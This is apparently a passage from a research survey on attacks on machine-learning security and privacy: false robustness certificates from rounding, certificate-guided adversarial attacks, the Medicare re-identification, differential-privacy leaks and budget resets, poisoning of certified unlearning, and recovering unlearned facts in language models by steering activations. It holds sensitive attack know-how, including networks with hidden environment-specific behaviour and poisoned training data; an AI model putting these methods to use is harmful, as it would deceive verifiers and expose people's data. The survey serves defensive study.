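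The rates for neural networks are also easy to misread. Jin and colleagues first found an adversarial example, then tested whether the verifier would certify a radius exactly equal to its distance from the original. The 15.83% is therefore the error rate at the edge of the safe region, and an ordinary certificate with some margin would fail much less often. They also report success rates of up to 21% against randomized smoothing with votes over 100 noisy copies, but the rate fell below 5% with 10,000 copies. Much of the 21% may be sampling error, which the experiment did not separate from rounding error.

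Jin and colleagues propose computing the radius with rounded interval arithmetic. Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius would not solve the problem in general, because some models accumulate much larger errors. Rounded interval arithmetic works with ranges, as interval bound propagation does, but it also rounds each lower end down and each upper end up. The software then reports the lower end of the final range as the radius. On random linear classifiers, this reduced the attack's success to 0% in both threat models. Jin and colleagues left neural networks to future work.

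Other researchers have found the same weakness. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, efficiently produced counterexamples to two neural network verifiers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that interval arithmetic may not be enough. Interval arithmetic correctly bounds the result of exact arithmetic, but the deployed network does not use exact arithmetic. Different hardware may add the same numbers in a different order and get a different total. They built networks with hidden behaviour that appears only in a particular computing environment, and these networks misled every verifier they tested.

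The best evidence on how much this matters in practice comes from *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026). Murray, who also works at the University of Melbourne, searched for false certificates on three normally trained image classifiers. The search found them only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, and found none for any test image at the radii researchers normally use for these models, between 0.141 and 0.3.

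The result changed when the attacker could set the model's weights. Murray added large values that cancel out in exact arithmetic but leave substantial rounding errors on a computer. The altered digit classifier was still 98.33% accurate, compared with 98.40% before, yet 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false. For the other two models, the search found counterexamples to 2.5% and 7.9% of certificates. The true figures may be higher because the search can miss counterexamples.

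Rounding therefore looks like a small risk for an organisation that trains its own model and a more serious risk for one that downloads a stranger's model. Murray also presents a certifier that adds a limit on the network's rounding error to the usual check. It takes milliseconds per input and reduces certified accuracy only slightly, except on CIFAR-10, where the drop is larger. The theory covers fairly simple networks and assumes standard rounding rules.

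### What an attacker can learn from a certificate

A certificate marks out a region around an input where an attacker cannot succeed, so an attacker searching for adversarial examples can skip that region. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses this information. An altered input that the model gets wrong also has a certified region, within which the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. After finding such an input, the attacker can undo part of the change while staying inside that region, which makes the change harder to notice.

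The researchers compared their attack with several standard ones on smoothed classifiers. The closest competitor was projected gradient descent (PGD), a step-by-step search that makes no use of certificates. Sizes in the table are straight-line distances:

| Images | Noise level σ | Success: new attack | Success: PGD | Median change: new attack | Median change: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.5 | 90% | 91% | 2.02 | 2.17 |
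| Handwritten digits | 1.0 | 97% | 99% | 2.23 | 2.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 91% | 92% | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 96% | 99% | 1.26 | 1.46 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 63% | 82% | 1.14 | 2.05 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 52% | 91% | 1.43 | 3.42 |

The new attack made smaller changes and was faster. On ImageNet it took about 5 seconds per photograph, compared with about 50 for PGD, but it also failed far more often. The median change sizes include only successful attacks, so an attack that succeeds mainly on easy images will tend to have a smaller median. The gap in size narrows after adjusting for each image's certified radius. At the higher noise level on ImageNet, the new attack's changes were 157% larger than the certified radius, and PGD's were 188% larger.

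No certificate was false, because the adversarial examples lay outside the certified radius of the original input, where the guarantee does not apply. The attack also shows how much a certificate could be improved, since the certificate gives a minimum distance to the nearest adversarial example and a successful attack gives a maximum. On CIFAR-10, the attack's changes were 56% larger than the certified radius.

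The experiments assume an attacker who knows roughly how much noise the system adds and can calculate how the votes respond to changes in the input. Someone with that much access could probably compute the certificates anyway. The results show that certificates are useful to such an attacker, but are weaker evidence that publishing them would endanger a system whose model is otherwise secret.

Cullen and colleagues nevertheless recommended in 2024 that operators release only the predicted class. Withholding only the radius would not help, because anyone who knows the vote shares and the noise level can recalculate it. The 2025 position paper likewise proposes restricting access to certificates. This fits awkwardly with the 2011 survey, which uses Kerckhoffs' principle to argue against relying on secrecy. The 2024 paper concedes that a determined attacker could train a substitute model, so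 secrecy would only make the attack harder and require more resources. An operator could still use confidential certificates to reject doubtful inputs, but customers would have to take the operator's word for them.

### User expectations and proposed reforms

The position paper raises the charge of "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. The concern is that users who hear about a guarantee will not ask which inputs, norm and radius it covers.

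The paper has no direct evidence that users of certificates make this mistake, as the studies of user perception it cites are about privacy guarantees. There may have been few users to study. Jin and colleagues knew of no deployed certified system in 2022, and Mangal and colleagues wrote in 2023 that practitioners had not widely adopted certified defences.

The research literature gives the premise some indirect support. Mangal and colleagues state in their theorem about checking inputs on arrival that an input which passes "is not an adversarial example". The condition that the attacker must stay within the certified radius appears only in the proof and the surrounding discussion. If specialists leave such an important condition out of a theorem, customers could easily miss it in a product description. An experiment could test this directly by showing people different descriptions of the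 same certified system.

Besides confidentiality, Cullen and colleagues propose audited code and shared comparisons of certification methods. The position paper appears to have no direct published reply, but other recent work supports both proposals.

A contest for comparing certificates could follow the model of VNN-COMP, a competition in which neural network verifiers attempt the same problems. It would need to cover more norms, since Mangal and colleagues noted in 2023 that VNN-COMP tested only l-infinity changes. It would also need a sensible score. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, argue that researchers should abandon one popular choice, the average radius over a test set. They matched the best average on CIFAR-10 without training for robustness on the full range of data. The constant classifier shows a similar flaw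 in this score, because adding more noise increases all its radii without making its answers more useful.

OpenDP, a project that develops and checks open-source privacy software, is the model for audits. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) shows why checking matters. It reports a bug in a published certifier that could make a fragile model look highly robust, and adversarial examples for 8,682 test inputs that the software had certified. It also presents a replacement whose code is proved correct. Murray's false certificates came from this replacement, because its proof assumed that the network itself ran in exact arithmetic.

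## Privacy of people in published and analysed data

Some attackers only want to learn about the people in a system's data, and leave the system working normally. Rubinstein has worked on three kinds of protection against them. De-identification removes or encodes names and other identifiers before an organisation releases records. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can change the result of an analysis. Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen data from a model already trained on it.

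### The Medicare release

On 1 August 2016 Australia's Department of Health published billing records for a random 10% of the people in Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The records covered medical services from 1984 to 2014 and subsidised prescriptions from 2003. *Health Data in an Open World* (Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague, 2017) gives the number of patients as about 2.9 million, while the national privacy regulator's report (OAIC, 2018) gives about 2.5 million.

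The department had left out names and addresses, replaced patient and provider numbers with codes, and kept only the year from each date of birth. It had also merged the states into four regions, deleted very rare services and shifted dates by up to 14 days. Each patient had the same code throughout, so anyone could follow a single medical history across three decades.

The researchers decoded the provider codes first. The department had calculated each code from the provider's real number by a fixed procedure and published an outline of that procedure. The researchers worked out the rest and reversed it to recover the real numbers. They reported the flaw on 8 September, and the department took the data offline the same day, after about 1,500 downloads. Random codes unrelated to the real numbers would have avoided the problem.

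In their first disclosure, *Deanonymizing the Medicare Benefits Schedule (MBS) and Pharmaceutical Benefits Schedule (PBS) dataset*, Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2016) still thought the department had been right to publish its method. Keeping it secret would have made the flaw harder for them to find without making the codes any safer. They recommended that governments publish such methods long before the data, so that outsiders can test them. This is Kerckhoffs' principle, which the 2011 survey had already applied to machine learning.

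### Why a few dates are enough

The researchers used a linkage attack without decoding the patient numbers. In such an attack, someone matches the readable fields of a record, such as dates and service codes, with facts known from elsewhere.

Vanessa Teague tried this on herself. The data contained 17,310 women with her year of birth. Only 59 of them had given birth in the same two years as she had, and 23 of those were in her home state. When she added her children's exact birthdays, allowing for the shifted dates, no records matched, so she was not in the sample.

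A rough calculation shows why so little information is needed. A birthday give or take two weeks covers 29 days, or about one thirteenth of a year. If births are spread evenly, about one woman in 158 would match on two birthdays by chance. Among 23 women, the expected number of chance matches is about 0.15. If Teague had been in the sample, her record would probably have been the only match.

Culnane and colleagues found more than 55,000 women whose combination of year of birth and childbirth dates was unique in the data. Shifting dates by up to 28 days would still have left 30,000 of them unique. A 90-day shift would have left more than 9,000 unique, but would have ruined the data for many studies of pregnancy. The true figures may be higher, because the researchers' matching test did not use the gap between two births. According to OAIC, the department moved all of a patient's dates by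 the same number of days, which left that gap exact.

A record that uniquely matches what is known about a person may still belong to someone else. The researchers collected public facts about well-known people, including mothers, footballers and politicians, and ran 43 searches. Seven returned a single match, and they thought three or four of these were probably correct, which is about as many as expected, since a 10% sample should contain roughly four of 43 people. One promising match, based on a senator's tuberculosis test, turned out to be false when national statistics showed four such tests in the relevant group.

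### The regulator and the proposed offence

Australian privacy law protects information about people who are "reasonably identifiable". In March 2018 the commissioner found that the doctors and other providers were reasonably identifiable but the patients were not. The department had breached three privacy principles, on governance, disclosure and security. It gave a legally enforceable undertaking to improve, and the investigation ended.

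The department defended the release as a resource for medical research and better health policy. It had thought it extremely unlikely that anyone with decryption skills would use them on the provider numbers. It argued that nobody had confirmed a re-identification of a patient and that the patients at risk had rare attributes. The commissioner accepted that the department had acted in good faith, and judged the risk to any given patient to be extremely low. *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019), the researchers' paper on re-identifying people in a second government release, this time in Victoria, notes that the health minister had reportedly claimed that no patient information had been compromised.

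The department had a point about confirmation. For the four matches based on surgery, the researchers could only put an upper limit on the chance of error, which ranged from 50% to 90%. But the 55,000 unique mothers fit poorly with the claim that only people with rare attributes were at risk. An average risk is also a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who already holds detailed records. Of the 2.1 million patients with records in 2014, nearly 900,000 had a unique total of Medicare benefits. A health insurer that knew its customers' totals could have found many of them in the data. The commissioner himself doubted whether anyone could de-identify such detailed data for full public release and keep it useful.

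The government also proposed to make re-identification a crime. A digest from the Australian Parliament (2017) records that the bill reached the Senate on 12 October 2016 and would have applied retrospectively from 29 September, the day after the government announced it. iTnews' *Govt could lose its battle to criminalise data re-identification* (2017) reported a maximum penalty of two years in jail. The government argued, in a passage quoted by an Australian Senate committee report, that advances in technology can defeat de-identification methods that were once sufficient.

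The committee split evenly. Labor and Greens senators, in a dissent also published by the Australian Parliament, called the bill disproportionate and objected that it neglected the agencies that release poorly de-identified data. InnovationAus' *Govt has another go at criminalising data re-identification* reports that the bill lapsed in 2019 and that the government later considered reintroducing it.

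Culnane and colleagues opposed the bill because it would deter the people who report flaws and do little to stop those who exploit them quietly. An insurer, for example, could link the government's data to a copy of its own database with the names removed, draw conclusions, delete the government data and only then reattach the names. The bill let the minister exempt particular groups but contained no general exemption for research.

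The team argued that governments should openly publish data about government, but not detailed records about individuals. Researchers could instead get controlled access to only the parts of those records they need, with penalties for misuse. For public release, the team suggested totals and other aggregates, using differential privacy to decide which are safe.

### What differential privacy guarantees

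Differential privacy is a property of the procedure that produces an answer. Let D and D′ be any two data sets that differ in one person's record, and let M be a procedure with some randomness in it. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set R of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ R]

One person's data can therefore change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1 the factor is 1.11, and at ε = 1 it is 2.72. A common variant adds a small number δ to the right-hand side to allow for rare failures.

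The guarantee holds whatever else the attacker knows, including data published years later. Suppose an attacker knows every record except one and thinks two versions of that record are equally likely. After seeing an answer with ε = 1, the attacker can be at most 73% sure which version is true (2.72 ÷ 3.72 ≈ 0.73), whereas de-identification sets no limit on how sure the attacker can be.

A count is the simplest case. Adding or removing one person changes it by at most 1, and this maximum change is called the count's sensitivity. The standard method adds random noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. The scale of the noise is the sensitivity divided by ε. Both are 1 here, so the scale is also 1.

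Suppose 120 patients in a data set have a certain disease, and the count would be 119 without one of them. The probability density of publishing 121 is ½e⁻¹, or 0.184, if that patient is included and ½e⁻², or 0.068, if not. The ratio is 2.72, exactly the permitted factor. About 95% of the time, the published figure will be within 3 of the true count. Errors of that size hardly matter for a count of 120, but they would obscure a count of one, such as the number of 48-year-olds who gave birth in a small state in a given year.

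### Sampling from a posterior

The necessary randomness can also come from sources other than added noise. *Bayesian Differential Privacy through Posterior Sampling* (Dimitrakakis, Nelson and colleagues, 2013; journal version 2017), which Rubinstein co-wrote, uses the uncertainty already present in Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each model that might explain the data, and uses the data to update those probabilities into a posterior. Under this method, the analyst keeps the posterior secret, draws N models from it at random, and answers every question from those models. Further questions cause no extra loss of privacy because the analyst never goes back to the data to answer them.

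The main result assumes that, under every model the prior allows, changing one record changes the data's log-probability by at most a constant L. The N samples are then 2NL-differentially private. The factor of 2 arises because Bayes' rule divides the data's probability under one model by its average over all models, and changing a record affects both.

Suppose the analyst is estimating the share of people with a disease, and the prior allows only shares between 40% and 60%. Changing one person's record from "no" to "yes" multiplies the probability of the data by at most 0.6 ÷ 0.4, so L is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. One sample then gives an ε of 0.81, and ten samples give 8.1. If the prior allows shares from 1% to 99%, one sample gives an ε of 9.2, which is very weak protection. If it allows a share of exactly zero, no finite L exists, because a positive case would be impossible at that share.

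The privacy therefore comes from ruling out extreme models in advance, which makes the answers less accurate if the truth is extreme. Dimitrakakis and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee for priors that only make extreme models very unlikely. Both results assume exact sampling from the posterior, but statisticians can often only approximate this for complicated models. Research on the method continues, for instance in *On Inherent Privacy of Posterior Sampling* (2026).

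### When the software breaks the guarantee

Privacy proofs assume ideal random numbers, which computers only approximate. *Are We There Yet?* (Jin, McMurtry and colleagues, 2021) examines two resulting flaws.

The first comes from rounding, which also invalidates some robustness certificates. Rounding limits a noise generator to certain values, so some published answers may be possible with one person's record and impossible without it. In that case, no value of ε holds. Mironov showed this for Laplace noise in 2011, and the new paper extended it to Gaussian noise, which developers use to train models with differential privacy.

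The second flaw affected generators that avoided rounding by producing whole numbers. They took longer to produce larger noise, so an observer who timed the calculation could estimate the noise and subtract it.

| Flaw | Software | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding | Go | A noisy count from credit records | The attacker could decide between two data sets at least 76% of the time, and was right in at least 99% of those cases |
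| Rounding | NumPy and PyTorch | The same count | The attacker could decide 1.7% to 92.8% of the time, and was right in at least 89% of those cases |
| Rounding | Opacus, Facebook's library for private training | Training on handwritten digits | Up to 92.56% correct guesses |
| Timing | Google's differential privacy library | A noisy sum from credit records | 69.15% correct guesses at ε = 1, and up to 99.65% at higher ε |

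The Opacus result shows a clear violation of the privacy guarantee. The experiment used values of ε up to 0.68, at which an attacker choosing between two equally likely data sets should be right at most 66% of the time. The attack's success rate even rose as the noise grew, because computers store large numbers less finely than small ones. However, the attack worked only when one image showed a different digit from all the others in its batch, and it did no better than guessing on ordinary mixed batches.

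The paper's success rates for the timing attack are harder to interpret, because an attacker who ignored running time would do almost equally well. By the formula for Laplace noise, choosing whichever data set had a true sum closer to the published one would be right 69.7% of the time at ε = 1 and 99.7% at ε = 10. The measured running time is better evidence of a leak, since it rose linearly with the size of the noise in both libraries tested.

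Jin and colleagues informed the libraries' maintainers, and the Opacus maintainers proposed a fix for the rounding flaw. The paper recommends whole-number noise from a generator that always takes the same time, or noise generated in advance. Padding the running time made computing the noisy sum about 10.5% slower. Models trained with sufficiently fine-grained discrete noise were as accurate as those trained with ordinary Gaussian noise.

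### Keeping track of the privacy budget

Each answer reveals a little more about the data, and in the simplest analysis the values of ε add up. If a system answers the same counting query 100 times at ε = 1, the total is 100. The average of those answers has a typical error of only about 0.14, small enough to reveal the exact count. Data owners therefore set a maximum total ε, called a privacy budget, and the system must stop answering once it reaches that total.

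In *Elephants Do Not Forget*, Jin, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) compared nine existing systems and found that only one kept its privacy budget in permanent storage. None protected the budget against a dishonest operator, who could restart the system with an old record of the budget or run several copies at once. Running the software inside secure hardware does not prevent this, because the hardware cannot check whether a stored record is the latest one. In a test on 1,000 census records, the researchers reset the budget in this way and averaged away much of the noise.

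Their remedy, ElephantDP, has a separate trusted service keep a fingerprint of the latest budget record. The system also saves each answer before sending it. After a crash it resends the saved answer, because a fresh one would contain new noise, and an attacker could average the answers to reduce the noise. Queries took 1.1 to 3.2 times as long as in an insecure version. The design assumes that the secure hardware works and does not address timing leaks, so it would also need the earlier fixes.

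### Machine unlearning

Differential privacy keeps each person's influence on a model small from the start. An ordinary model may depend heavily on someone's data, and European and Californian law allows that person to ask the organisation to erase the data later. Retraining without the data is the surest way to remove its influence, but it takes a lot of computation. Unlearning tries to reach nearly the same result by making a small adjustment to the trained model.

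Certified removal, a method that Guo and colleagues published in 2020, makes "nearly the same" precise. Its formula resembles the one for differential privacy, but it compares the adjusted model with a model retrained without the erased record. The probability of any outcome under either model may be at most e^ε times its probability under the other, plus δ. Developers add randomness during training to hide small errors. The system keeps an upper bound on the total error, which grows with each quick deletion, and retrains from scratch when the bound passes a threshold. Guo and colleagues found that retraining was about 1,000 times slower than a quick deletion.

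Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2021), in *Hard to Forget*, showed how an attacker could use this safeguard against the organisation. The attacker poisons the training set with slightly altered examples, then asks for their deletion. The attacker chooses the alterations so that each deletion uses up as much of the error allowance as possible.

| Data | Quick deletions before retraining, normal | Under attack |
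|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, ten classes | 71.6 | 18.5 |
| Handwritten digits, two classes | 132 | 8.15 |
| Pictures of clothing | 119 | 38.9 |
| Phone sensor readings | 42.2 | 8.95 |

Accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would have missed the attack. If retraining takes 1,000 times as much computation as a quick deletion, the attack on the two-class digits multiplies the average computation per deletion by about 13, but that is still only a ninth of what retraining every time would take. At some other settings, though, every poisoned deletion triggered retraining, and the benefit of unlearning disappeared. The attack worked about as well when the attacker had only similar data instead of the real training set.

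Developers can make a model less sensitive to individual examples, but this tends to reduce accuracy. They can also try to filter out suspicious examples, but some legitimate ones also have a large influence on the model. The experiments covered only linear models, and Marchant and colleagues noted that certified unlearning was not yet feasible for deep neural networks.

Developers of large language models mostly use unlearning methods that lack such a proof. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), Xiang, Ohrimenko, Rubinstein and colleagues tested whether a model that forgets a fact in one language also forgets it in others. They trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B, on facts about 200 invented authors, then trained them to answer "I don't know" to questions about two of these authors. The experiments used English, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish.

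Forgetting spread unevenly across languages. A Qwen model that had learned the facts in Turkish scored 99 out of 100 on Turkish questions about the chosen authors. Unlearning in Turkish lowered that score by 95 points, in English by 55, in German by 29, in Chinese by 17 and in Russian by 16. Unlearning in English removed much of the model's ability to answer in Turkish even though it had scored only 11 on the English questions.

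The researchers attribute this to an internal representation of facts that the languages share. Unlearning mostly changed the later layers of the network, which put an answer into words, and left much of the shared representation intact. The researchers measured how unlearning a different group of authors shifted the model's internal activity, and reversed that shift while the model was answering. This recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. They chose the strength of the correction using the forgotten facts themselves, so these figures estimate the worst case. An attacker would also need access to the model's internals, which anyone has for a downloadable model but not for one behind a company's interface.

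Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, found the same weakness in a benchmark of 174 combinations of language and script. Unlearning in every language damaged the model's other abilities more, so they developed a way to choose a smaller set of languages from which forgetting should spread furthest. Xiang and colleagues caution that their results concern simple facts added late in training, and that unlearning may affect models differently when it targets what they learned at the start.
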